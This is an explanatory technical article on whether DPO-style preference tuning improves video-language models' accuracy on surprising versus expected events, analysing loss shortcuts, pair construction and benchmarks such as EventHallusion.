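# Does preference tuning help video-language models with surprising events? Scoring expected and unexpected events separately

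## What does it mean for an event in a video to fit or break a model's expectations?

A video-language model takes video frames and a question or instruction as input and answers in text. Its answers still sometimes describe what usually happens in a certain kind of scene when the video shows something else. Developers try to reduce these errors with preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers where one counts as better. Tuned models tend to score higher on tests of these errors, but the gain could come from surprising events, ordinary ones, or both.

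The running example is a clip of a girl who sits on a bicycle without riding it. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested two open models, Video-LLaVA and ShareGPT4Video, on such a clip. Both answered that the girl was sitting on the bicycle and riding it.

### From frames to an answer

Most of these models share one design, and *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. The system samples two frames per second, usually up to a maximum of 128 frames. A vision transformer (a neural network for images) turns patches of each frame into lists of numbers. A smaller module, the connector, pools these and converts them into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then writes the answer token by token, computing at each step the probability of every possible next token, given the video,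 the question and the answer so far.

Much of the information in a video can be lost before the model starts to answer. With a cap of 128 frames, a ten-minute video yields about one frame every 4.7 seconds, and a fall or a collision can happen between frames. Google warns in its Gemini documentation that fast action may lose detail at the default rate of one frame per second, though some newer Gemini models can choose which stretches to inspect and at what frame rate. Motion is also a weak point. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), many systems apply an image encoder to the sampled frames and leave the modelling of time to later modules.

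A single frame of a girl on a bicycle looks much the same whether she is riding or sitting still. The evidence is in whether the wheels turn and the background shifts from frame to frame. Sometimes the sampled frames don't settle what happened. *EvOrderBench* (2026), a test built on videos of people handling objects, includes inputs whose frames show that two actions took place but not which came first. The right answer is then that the order is unclear, yet most open models pick an order once the frames show at least one of the actions.

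### Hallucination and the two kinds of prior

A hallucination is a statement about a video that the video does not support. The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more narrowly as fluent and plausible text that contradicts what the video visibly shows. It separates errors about things that are in the video from claims that have no visual basis. For example, a model that reports a person standing up has distorted a visible event if the person actually sat down, and has fabricated an event if the person never moved. The girl's bicycle ride is what the survey calls an object-action fabrication, in which the presence of an object leads the model to infer an action.

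Many fabrications come from a prior, which is what a model expects before it processes the video, learned from how often events occur in its training data. A model "expects" an answer when it assigns that answer a high probability whatever the frames contain, or based on very little in them. Zhang and colleagues trace such expectations to two stages of training.

The first is a language prior. The language model inside the system has processed a huge amount of text, in which some events are very common. In their example, a model asked whether the person in a video is drinking coffee may say yes because "person drinks coffee" is a familiar phrase. The second is a vision-language correlation, which the model picks up when it learns to connect pictures with words. Images of a person with a bicycle mostly come with captions about riding, so the two objects together are enough to suggest riding.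 This prior applies only after the encoder has picked out the objects, so it depends on what objects the video shows but not on what happens in it. In the bicycle clip, both priors push the model toward riding, since the question mentions riding and the frames show a girl and a bicycle.

Taking the video away isolates the language prior. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, asked about the steps of cooking videos after replacing every frame with black. The correct response was an option to abstain. People chose it every time, GPT-5-nano 57% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%. Over the blank videos, unrelated videos and videos with their steps rearranged, between 56% and 70% of each model's errors consisted of the answer that the usual procedure would suggest. For people the figure was 2.6%. (The measure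 counts only errors, so it does not rank models by accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 69% of the rearranged videos and still had one of the highest shares.)

A prior-consistent event matches what the model or a person would expect from the scene and the question, and a prior-violating event departs from that expectation. The model's expectation and the person's can differ. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* relays a complaint from one user in Australia, which has no wild raccoons, whose Gemini-powered cameras kept reporting cats as raccoons. People who live there expect to see cats in their gardens, but if the site is right to guess that the training data were not international enough, the cats departed from the model's expectation. This is a single anecdote about an animal rather than an event, but anyone who sorts test videos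 into expected and unexpected has to choose whose expectation to use.

This is hard to detect in ordinary footage because, as Sethuraman and colleagues point out, the answer a shortcut would give is usually also the answer the video supports. If the girl really is riding, a model may get "she is riding" from the frames or from its prior, and we cannot tell which from the correct answer alone.

A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the relevant signal may never have entered the model's representation of the video, or it may have entered and then been overridden by the prior. Sethuraman and colleagues tested one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether information is readable from the model's internal activations. Camera motion was barely readable at any stage, with probe accuracy of 39% at the vision encoder and 32–37% afterwards, against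 25% for guessing. For the failures that they attribute to priors, the signal was readable at the encoder but faded to chance level in the late layers of the language model. Training that changes only how the language model answers could in principle repair failures where the signal fades, but it has little signal to use when the encoder barely captures it.

### Three ways to break an expectation

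Some events are rare but physically possible. They are less common than another event that the same objects suggest. Three scenes from Zhang and colleagues are examples: the girl on the stationary bicycle, a woman on a paddle board who falls into the water, and people standing in a traffic lane while a car drives along the pedestrian crossing.

Other videos show familiar events out of their usual order. *What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a video about making a campfire, in which someone arranges stones around pine needles, lights the needles and ends up with ashes. GPT-4o ordered these events correctly. When the researchers swapped the first and last segments, so that the ashes came first, GPT-4o gave the same answer. Each event is ordinary on its own, so a model can recognise all of them and still get the order wrong. On one set of instructional videos, GPT-4o ordered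 all the events correctly 41% of the time for the originals and 2% of the time for shuffled versions. Among videos that a model ordered correctly before shuffling and incorrectly afterwards, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated their first answer in 78% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

People also rely on typical sequences. It is sensible to think that someone who walks into a kitchen and reaches for ingredients is probably about to cook. Such an expectation becomes a problem when it persists despite contrary evidence.

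The remaining kind of event is physically impossible. Research on such events is older than video-language models. *FADE* (2026) describes early "violation-of-expectation" studies, in which models had to tell physically plausible events from impossible ones. In *When Perception Collides with Priors*, Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026) used video generators to make short clips with a realistic beginning and end but an impossible middle, such as a banana turning into a phone. On multiple-choice questions about what the video showed, the open model InternVL3.5 scored 96.7% for normal videos and 28.8% for impossible ones, which is close to guessing among four options. Gemini 3 Flash dropped much less, from 93.5% to 87.7%. People scored 100% on both kinds of video.

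Tong and colleagues also gave InternVL3.5 written captions in place of the impossible videos, and its score rose to 99.2%. The model handled bizarre events well when they were described in text, so its errors on the videos arise somewhere between the frames and the answer.

They also describe the opposite error. In some questions, they told the model to disregard the video and answer from common sense, and several of the models that had reported impossible events well did badly on these. LLaVA-Video scored 72.6% on what the video showed and 27.7% on what would normally happen. A model that always repeats the frames therefore has a different fixed habit and has not learned to weigh the frames against its prior.

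These kinds can overlap. Sethuraman and colleagues played a video of a melting candle backwards, so that the candle rebuilt itself, and the model described ordinary melting. That video breaks both the usual order of events and the laws of physics. The kinds are still worth separating because they require different abilities. A model must track the order of events to get the campfire right, but it could get the banana right from a few clear frames if it reported what they show. An improvement on one kind therefore may not carry over to another.

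### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair for the bicycle clip consists of the video, the question "Is the girl riding the bicycle?", the preferred answer "No" and the rejected answer "Yes". This is a text preference because the video stays fixed and the answers differ (a visual preference keeps the answer fixed and changes the video).

Older methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function can do the job of both steps. Their method, DPO, raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and measures both against a frozen reference model. They wrote it for text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VistaDPO*, give the version with a video among the inputs. It is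 easiest to write in two steps. Each answer $y$ first gets a score:

$$
r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)}
$$

The loss then compares the scores of the two answers in a pair:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $v$ is the video and $x$ the question.
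- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid v,x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. For an answer of several tokens, the log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens.
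- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference tuning.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the method penalises departures from the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The score $r(y)$ is an implicit reward for an answer. It is positive if the answer is more probable than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and it pushes harder on pairs where the rejected answer still has the higher reward.

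As a made-up example, suppose the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The model in training starts out identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. After some updates, "No" has risen to 0.4 and "Yes" has dropped to 0.6. The log-ratio is now $\log(0.4/0.2) \approx 0.693$ for "No" and $\log(0.6/0.8) \approx -0.288$ for "Yes". The difference is 0.981, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.098. Since $\sigma(0.098) \approx 0.525$, the loss has fallen to about 0.645.

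The loss has fallen and the probabilities have moved in the right direction, but a model that outputs its most probable answer still answers that the girl is riding. The answer changes only when the probability of "No" passes 0.5, where the loss is about 0.626. The DPO loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved relative to the reference model, while accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable.

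### What tuning would have to improve

Prior-violating and prior-consistent events need separate scores to show whether tuning on thousands of such pairs improves accuracy on both or only on the expected kind. Scoring surprising events alone is not enough, because a model that had merely become more likely to answer "No" would be right about the stationary bicycle but wrong about a girl who really is riding.

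The answer matters most where users need to hear about the unusual event, as with home-security cameras. Wyze, a camera maker with more than 13 million users by its own count, has offered AI descriptions of footage since early 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* (2026). An owner gains little from an accurate description of an ordinary afternoon. Software has also begun to act on these descriptions. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* (2026) reports that users can now set household routines to start when the camera model recognises an event, and that the system already identifies events such as breaking glass. A routine triggered by breaking glass would not start if the model reported the usual scene instead.

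False alarms are also a problem. A Wyze owner in Houston was at work when her camera sent an alert that her neighbour's house was on fire. She hurried out to a hallway to play the video, which showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car.

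## Why might preference tuning favour one kind of event?

DPO trains a model to prefer one of two answers, and the model can often learn which one to prefer without using the video. If the preferred answer is usually the expected one, the model can do well on the training pairs by becoming more confident about what usually happens. It can likewise learn to favour surprising answers if those are usually preferred. Which kind of event tuning favours therefore depends a lot on how developers make the pairs.

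### Changes that ignore the video and changes that depend on it

Tuning changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ by

$$
\Delta(y \mid v,x) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid v,x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)
$$

This is the implicit reward $r(y)$ without the factor $\beta$. It has two parts:

$$
\Delta(y \mid v,x) = b(y \mid x) + g(y \mid v,x)
$$

Here $b$ is the average change over many videos that could accompany the question, and $g$ is the difference between this video's change and that average. If tuning makes "Yes" more probable by the same factor whatever the clip shows, $b$ is the whole change. If the change is larger for clips in which the wheels turn, that difference appears in $g$.

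In a text preference, the difference in rewards that enters the DPO loss is

$$
\beta\,\bigl[b(y_w \mid x) - b(y_l \mid x)\bigr] + \beta\,\bigl[g(y_w \mid v,x) - g(y_l \mid v,x)\bigr]
$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the two brackets, so a model can reduce the loss on a pair by increasing the first bracket and leaving the second at zero. For the bicycle pair, the model would then become more likely to answer "No" whatever the girl is doing.

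This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every model trained with this loss. It shows that a shortcut exists, but experiments are needed to find out whether models use it.

### Ninety expected answers in a hundred

Suppose a dataset has 100 text preferences. In 90 the preferred answer describes the expected event, and in 10 it describes a surprising one. Suppose also that the model can tell from the text alone which answer is the expected one. A video-blind rule gives the expected answer the same advantage $m$ in every pair, where $m$ is the difference in rewards. The average loss is

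$$
L(m) = -0.9 \log \sigma(m) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-m)
$$

Before tuning, $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.9$, which gives $m = \log 9 \approx 2.197$ and a loss of 0.325. The rule therefore reduces the loss by more than half without using any information from the videos.

| Pairs | Loss before tuning | Loss under the best video-blind rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with the expected answer preferred | 0.693 | 0.105 |
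| 10 with the surprising answer preferred | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| All 100 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

The loss on the surprising pairs has more than tripled, although the average suggests that training is going well.

Minimising the loss still gives the model some incentive to use the video. Once the blind rule has reduced the loss as far as it can, the ten surprising pairs account for about 71% of the remaining loss, and only $g$ can reduce it further. A model that used the frames correctly could bring the loss close to zero on all 100 pairs, provided that the frames contain the signal and training lasts long enough for the model to learn it.

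The blind rule can badly distort short answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 2.197 becomes a log-probability difference of 21.97, which multiplies the odds of the expected answer by about 3.5 billion. In a yes-or-no question, evidence from the video could hardly ever outweigh that. A real training run may stop far short of this point, but it would still move the model in that direction.

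How far the blind rule can lower the loss depends on the mix of pairs. It can reach a loss of 0.056 with 99 expected answers in 100, but cannot lower the loss at all with 50 in 100.

### Do models take the shortcut?

Image models seem able to learn from preference pairs without using the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a small image model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a test of hallucination in answers about images, the version trained without images scored about the same as the other, or slightly better.

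Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how often models can pick the preferred answer from the text alone. They trained reward models on pairs from three image datasets, using a loss of the same form as DPO's. Models that never received an image picked the preferred answer in 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% of test pairs, compared with 87.1%, 100% and 87.0% for models that received images. The researchers then tested the models trained with images on pairs from the other datasets. Accuracy was on average 39.5 percentage points lower on pairs where the text-only shortcut failed than on pairs where it worked.

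These shortcuts need not involve expected events. In POVID, the dataset with the 99.5% figure, the rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted. These insertions often add detail irrelevant to the question, which a model can learn to penalise. So $b$ can reflect length or style as well as a prior about what usually happens, and a high text-only score is not enough to determine which.

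DPO may also learn too much from easy pairs. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs by the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, counting pairs with a large gap as easy. They measured the gap mainly by how well each answer matched the image according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and by how probable each answer was under an existing image model. Throughout DPO training, rewards stayed lower on hard held-out pairs than on easy ones.

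They also ranked the data by difficulty and trained a separate model on each quarter. When they measured difficulty with CLIP, the model trained on the hardest quarter invented an object in 41.3% of its responses on one test of object hallucination, compared with 52.7% for the model trained on the easiest. When they used answer probability instead, the rates were nearly equal, at 46.7% for the hardest quarter and 46.3% for the easiest, so the benefit of hard pairs depends on how one measures difficulty. Their method, DA-DPO, increases $\beta$ for easy pairs, which keeps the model closer to the reference model on those pairs.

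Expected events may well be overrepresented among the easy pairs, though an easy pair need not involve an expected event. If a model already gives the correct answer a much higher probability, its prior probably agrees with that answer. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether expected events are overrepresented in this way. All three studies used still images, and none sorted its results by how surprising the scene was.

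### Keeping the answer and changing the video

Wang and colleagues responded by adding a visual preference to ordinary DPO. They used pairs of images. For videos, where $v_w$ supports the answer and $v_l$ does not, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta(y_w \mid v_w,x) - \beta\,\Delta(y_w \mid v_l,x)\bigr)\bigr]
$$

Since the answer and the question are the same on both sides, $b(y_w \mid x)$ appears twice and cancels. The difference in rewards is

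$$
\beta\,\bigl[g(y_w \mid v_w,x) - g(y_w \mid v_l,x)\bigr]
$$

A change that is equal for every video leaves the loss at 0.693, no matter how common the event is in the dataset. To lower the loss, the model has to treat the two videos differently.

This argument has a small gap, because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer "Yes" a probability of 0.8 on the real clip and 0.4 on an altered one, and tuning divides the odds of "Yes" by four on both clips, without regard to what they show. The probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.14. The fall is proportionally larger on the altered clip, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops slightly, from 0.693 to 0.665, even though the model has become less likely to answer correctly on the real clip. In this example, dividing the odds by the same factor on both clips cannot reduce the loss below 0.640, however large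 the factor, so the shortcut is much weaker than in text preferences.

Wang and colleagues observed that the preferred answer can lose probability in ordinary DPO too. They added a term that penalises the model when the preferred answer's reward on the original image falls below a set value, which is zero by default.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, separately object that the visual loss does not follow from the theory behind DPO. In the derivation of DPO, the reward also includes a term that depends on the question and the image but not on the answer. This term cancels out only when the two answers share an image, yet the visual loss omits it even when the images differ. The loss can still be useful without this theoretical justification.

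Their alternative pairs two similar images and uses the correct answer for each as the rejected answer for the other. For the bicycle, one clip would show a girl riding and the other a girl sitting still. A preference for "riding" that ignores the video helps with one clip and hurts equally with the other, so the average loss cannot fall below 0.693 without visual information. If each pair combined an expected event with a surprising one, the dataset would also contain equal numbers of both. Liu and colleagues instead matched images by similarity.

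### When the expected answer is the rejected one

Some developers deliberately train models against the answers their prior favours. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, masked the image, let the model answer from the question alone, and used the result as a rejected answer. Temporal preference optimisation (TPO) may have a similar effect, because its rejected answers come from irrelevant or incomplete clips.

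If the expected answer is the rejected one in 90 of 100 pairs, the earlier arithmetic applies with the sign reversed. The model can lower its loss to 0.325 by disfavouring expected answers, again without using the video. This would produce the bias towards "No" mentioned earlier, and might also make the model leave out common events when it describes a video freely.

Blind answers are also sometimes right. In an example from Zhang, Tang and colleagues, a model without access to the image may give the correct colour for a brown bear and the wrong one for a polar bear. Rejecting both answers would penalise the model for a correct statement about the ordinary bear. Their loss reduces the influence of such pairs:

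$$
\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1 - \sigma(m)^q}{q}
$$

Here $m$ is the difference in rewards, as before. When $q$ is close to 0, this is the DPO loss. When $q$ is 1, it is $1-\sigma(m)$, which never exceeds 1, even when the model ranks a pair very badly. The researchers checked 100 generated answers by hand and found that the mistakenly rejected ones tended to have smaller margins. They therefore increase $q$ when the average margin in a training batch is small.

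They measured the effect on VLind-Bench, which tests how far image models rely on language priors. A higher score means less reliance. LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 0 before tuning, 25.4 after DPO on an existing dataset, and 44.0 with the new pairs and loss. The 13B version scored 20.9, 21.2 and 25.1. Ordinary DPO therefore did not increase the reliance on priors, but it left much of it in place. Training with mDPO's visual preferences gave lower scores than ordinary DPO on both models, 0.4 for the 7B and 16.9 for the 13B. Cancelling $b$ removes one shortcut, but it does not guarantee that the model learns the visual differences that matter.

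Avoidance appeared in one of these experiments. After mDPO, the share of Bunny's image descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but the share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. This is not inevitable, since Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that their 7B model hallucinated less after tuning while mentioning slightly more of the real objects (54.1%, up from 51.0%). Both results concern objects in still images, so they are weak evidence about whether a video model would stop reporting common events.

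### LLaVA-Hound-DPO and its caption-based judge

The first of the main video methods uses only text preferences. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, made the pairs for their model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, in five steps:

1. GPT-4V received ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos and wrote a detailed caption.
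2. ChatGPT turned 80,000 of the captions into questions with reference answers, three per caption.
3. The video-language model, after ordinary fine-tuning on this material, answered 20,000 of the questions six times each.
4. ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 5. It received the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and the caption, but no frames.
5. The researchers picked a random answer with a score of at least 3 as the preferred one and a random answer with a lower score as the rejected one. They dropped any question whose six answers all fell on the same side, which left about 17,000 pairs.

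The judge in step 4 gets its information about the video only from the caption. If a woman falls off her paddle board between two of the ten frames, the caption may not mention it. GPT-4V may also have priors that favour expected events. If it captions the stationary bicycle clip as "a girl rides a bicycle", ChatGPT will write a reference answer with the same mistake and then prefer the answer that repeats it. The surprising video would then train the model to report the expected event. How often this happened is unknown.

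The researchers compared their judge with GPT-4V working directly from frames, on 490 videos. Leaving out ties, the two agreed on the better answer in over 70% of cases. This moderately supports using captions, but GPT-4V had also written the captions, so the two judges could share its mistakes. The comparison also does not separate ordinary events from surprising ones.

Step 5 filters out some of the most useful cases even when the captions are correct. Suppose the model has a strong prior and describes the stationary bicycle correctly only 5% of the time. If the six answers are independent, the chance that at least one is right is about 26%. In the other 74% of cases, all six are wrong and the researchers drop the question. A question that the model gets right half the time has about a 97% chance of producing a usable pair. The 5% and 50% rates are made up, but it follows from the selection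 rule that the model's most confident mistakes are the least likely to become training pairs.

Surprising events were probably uncommon to begin with. The videos come from two general collections and one of human activities, and the researchers did not look for unusual events.

### VistaDPO's five levels

For VistaDPO, Huang and colleagues started from questions with known answers in 14 existing video datasets, so they did not depend on new captions. GPT-4 rephrased the correct answer as the preferred one and wrote two rejected answers, one wrong but relevant to the video and one unrelated to it. The set has about 7,200 items on 3,878 videos. PhD students marked when and where the important objects appear, and the team dropped items on which two annotators disagreed.

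The loss adds up comparisons at five levels:

- **Response:** the preferred answer against the two rejected ones, for the same video. The relevant wrong answer has a weight of 0.7 and the unrelated one 0.3.
- **Video:** the real video against an unrelated one from the same training batch.
- **Clip:** the segment that matters for the question against a segment that does not.
- **Object:** a key frame against the same frame with the important region masked.
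- **Token:** a term that compares the tuned model with the reference model word by word, along the preferred and the rejected answer, for the same frame.

The response and token levels compare answers, so a video-blind rule can help there. At the video, clip and object levels, it should cancel as long as the answer stays fixed. The published formula for the video level leaves unclear whether it does, because it lists only the preferred answer among its inputs but includes the rejected answer in its second term. If the training code follows that term, $b(y_w \mid x) - b(y_l \mid x)$ remains in the loss. The clip and object levels use the same form, so they have the same problem.

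Some of the answers are easy to guess without watching the video. One question asks what a woman does after opening a bottle. The preferred answer is that she takes a sip, and the two rejected answers are that she puts the bottle back without drinking and that she pours the contents into a glass. Someone who hadn't seen the video would probably choose the sip. A few printed examples cannot show how common such pairs are, but researchers could measure this with a text-only model like those of Li and colleagues.

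This dataset can include a surprising event only if one of its 14 source datasets contains the event and a question about it. Huang and colleagues sorted their items by type of error, such as object, action or location, not by how expected the answer is. Only 200 of the items, under 3%, concern the sequence of events. VistaDPO's results on surprising events therefore need to be examined separately.

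### Altered videos as negatives in VDPO and PaMi-VDPO

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, first tried a simpler method called VDPO. It keeps the question and answer from an ordinary training example and alters the video to make the rejected video. It uses the visual loss described above, so it needs no rejected answers and no judge. The researchers used about 10,000 examples and altered the videos in several ways, including cropping the frames, shuffling or reversing them, changing the frame rate, and substituting another clip from the same video or a different one.

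Clips from a different video were too easy to tell apart from the original and taught the model little. Subtler alterations reduced hallucination more but made training unstable, partly because of what the researchers call false rejections. Reversing a clip makes an answer about the order of events wrong, but an answer about where the objects are may still be right. The loss lowers the probability of that answer on the reversed clip anyway. To test this explanation, the researchers used GPT-4o to select 3,000 questions about time and used shuffled videos in training only for those questions. Training was more stable than with 3,000 randomly chosen questions, and performance on general tests held up better.

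PaMi-VDPO is meant to avoid false rejections without sorting the questions. Its "close-to-far" selection starts with two subtle alterations of each video, usually another clip from the same video and a shuffled version. It then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution for each altered clip differs from its output distribution for the original. The clip that changes the output more gets more weight in the loss, on the assumption that it is more likely to be a true rejection.

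The weighting is milder than the word "selection" suggests. With natural logarithms, the divergence between two distributions cannot exceed 0.693, so the published formula gives one of two clips at most two-thirds of the weight. A false rejection therefore keeps at least a third. Equal weights still gave most of the benefit, with an average gain of 4.6 points on hallucination tests, compared with 5.3 for the published weights.

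A strong prior can also cause the selection to miss useful clips. Suppose the original clip shows a girl riding, and another clip from the same video shows her sitting on the bicycle after it has stopped. The second clip would be an excellent negative for "She is riding." But a model with a strong enough prior will answer "riding" for both clips, so the divergence will be close to zero and the useful clip will get no more weight than a useless one. This follows from the formula, but Ding and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

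Neither version requires the original videos to be surprising. Ordinary videos can still teach a model to withhold the usual answer when the frames no longer support it. That is closer to what the bicycle clip requires than a rule about which answer sounds right. However, the altered video is not paired with a correct answer. The model learns that "riding" fits the altered video less well, but it gets no example in which "She is sitting still" is correct. The data include a correct description of a surprising event only when an original video happens to show such an event.

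One clip in the researchers' comparison shows a man asleep on a gym floor. The model tuned with ordinary DPO described a stretching routine. The PaMi-VDPO model described a person lying on his back, which GPT-4o judged consistent with a man sleeping. The researchers chose this single example, and even the accepted description added that he was possibly recovering from a workout.

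## Which existing tests separate expected from unexpected events?

Measuring whether a tuned model has become better with surprising events in general takes a test with many surprising videos and enough ordinary ones for comparison. EventHallusion, the source of the bicycle clip, comes fairly close because it uses real footage and reports accuracy on rare and common events separately. Its comparison group is weak, though, because every yes-or-no question about a common event names something that did not happen. Other tests use edited or generated videos, which give researchers more control over what is surprising but are less natural.

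### How EventHallusion chose its videos

Zhang and colleagues point out that public video datasets such as ActivityNet record daily life, so they mostly contain events that models have already learned to predict. The researchers instead searched video platforms by hand for infrequent but plausible events. They kept a video only if all three annotators agreed that its event was uncommon. They also blurred any captions in the picture so that a model could not read the answer from them.

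The unanimous vote filters out events that only one person finds odd. But it reflects the expectations of three people, which may differ from a model's, and it doesn't measure how rare an event is. A sheep on a skateboard and a woman falling off a paddle board both count as rare, though the fall must be far more common. The test therefore can't show whether accuracy drops steadily as events become less likely.

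The videos fall into three categories:

- **Entire** (109 videos): a rare event fills the whole video.
- **Mix** (193 videos): common and rare events alternate, as when a woman paddles normally and then falls in.
- **Misleading** (95 videos): the video shows a common event, and the question names a different common event that did not happen.

*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts. They add up to 397 videos, which Zhang and colleagues round to 400. The videos come with 409 yes-or-no questions and 302 requests for a description, one for each Entire and Mix video. *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* (2026) gives the videos' average length as 11.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues preferred short videos because frequent scene changes would add difficulties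 unrelated to priors.

The published percentages fit 114 yes-or-no questions for Entire, 193 for Mix and 102 for Misleading, since each percentage must correspond to a whole number of correct answers. One question on Entire changes the score by almost 0.9 points, and a score of 62% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so small differences between models in this category could easily be due to chance.

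### Questions, descriptions and judges

A yes-or-no question about an Entire video usually describes a common event that the model would expect but the video does not show. For the clip in which people stand in the traffic lane while a car drives along the crossing, the question is whether the car is in its lane, waiting for the pedestrians to cross.

Mix has two kinds of yes-or-no question. One asks whether someone did a certain thing in the entire video, and the other asks whether "any accident or anything unexpected" happened. The second kind prompts the model to look for a surprise, whereas a model that describes security camera footage for the camera's owner has to notice the event unprompted.

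The researchers score these answers by comparing the first word with the correct "Yes" or "No". The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it can mark correct answers wrong. In one published example, the correct answer is "Yes", and ShareGPT4Video replies with a full sentence saying that the person is indeed driving the car. The rule, applied strictly, would give that reply no credit because its first word isn't "Yes".

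For descriptions, the model is told only to describe the video in detail. GPT-4o, without access to the video, then compares the description with a short statement of what happened. In one case, the statement was that a sheep is skateboarding. Video-LLaVA described a goat walking along with a skateboard under its legs, and GPT-4o marked this wrong.

The judge's instructions differ between categories. For Entire, the description has to be consistent with the rare event. For Mix, it only has to mention the event, so a description that includes both the woman's fall and an invented second accident could still pass. For Misleading, the description also can't include anything unrelated to the true event. In all three, the judge ignores mistakes about objects and surroundings.

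Zhang and colleagues also gave the test to three people, who answered almost all the questions correctly. This suggests the questions are clear and the videos contain enough evidence. For comparison, the researchers asked about objects in the same videos, which a viewer can often identify from a single frame. Two of the models did about as well as people on these questions but much worse on the questions about events.

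### Why Misleading is only an approximate control

The Misleading category includes an example much like the bicycle clip. A man kneels beside a bicycle and works on a tyre, and the question is whether he is sitting on the bicycle and riding it. Nothing in the video is unusual, yet ShareGPT4Video answered "Yes".

A clean prior-consistent item would show someone riding, and the correct answer would be "Yes". The correct answer is "No" for both the repair clip and the girl on the stationary bicycle, but the bicycle and the wording of the question push the model towards "Yes". So the same prior can cause errors on both Misleading and Entire, even though only the Entire video shows a rare event.

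This can distort the comparison in either direction. A model that agrees with most questions will do badly on Misleading questions even if it recognises ordinary events well. VideoChatGPT, one of the weaker models in the 2024 results, scored 21.57% on them. A model that answered "No" to everything would get every Misleading question right without using the video.

In Mix, by contrast, the correct answer is "Yes" when the question asks whether something unexpected happened in a video that contains an accident. If a model simply becomes more inclined to answer "No", we expect its scores to rise on Misleading, probably rise on Entire, and fall on many Mix questions.

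*Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training-free method that changes how a model spreads its attention over the frames while it answers. The method raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 28.95% to 52.63% on Entire and from 41.18% to 77.45% on Misleading, but lowered it from 58.03% to 46.63% on Mix. The model may have used the frames better in some videos and worse in others, or it may have become more likely to say "No". Reporting accuracy separately for questions with "Yes" and "No" as the correct answer would help distinguish these explanations.

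Descriptions are a better control, because the instruction names no event at all. *Tarsier2* (2025), which presents a model for detailed video description, includes description scores for all three categories, although the usual set of 302 descriptions leaves out Misleading:

| Model | Entire | Mix | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 54.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.5% | 40.9% | 80.0% |
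| Tarsier2-7B | 54.6% | 53.1% | 93.7% |

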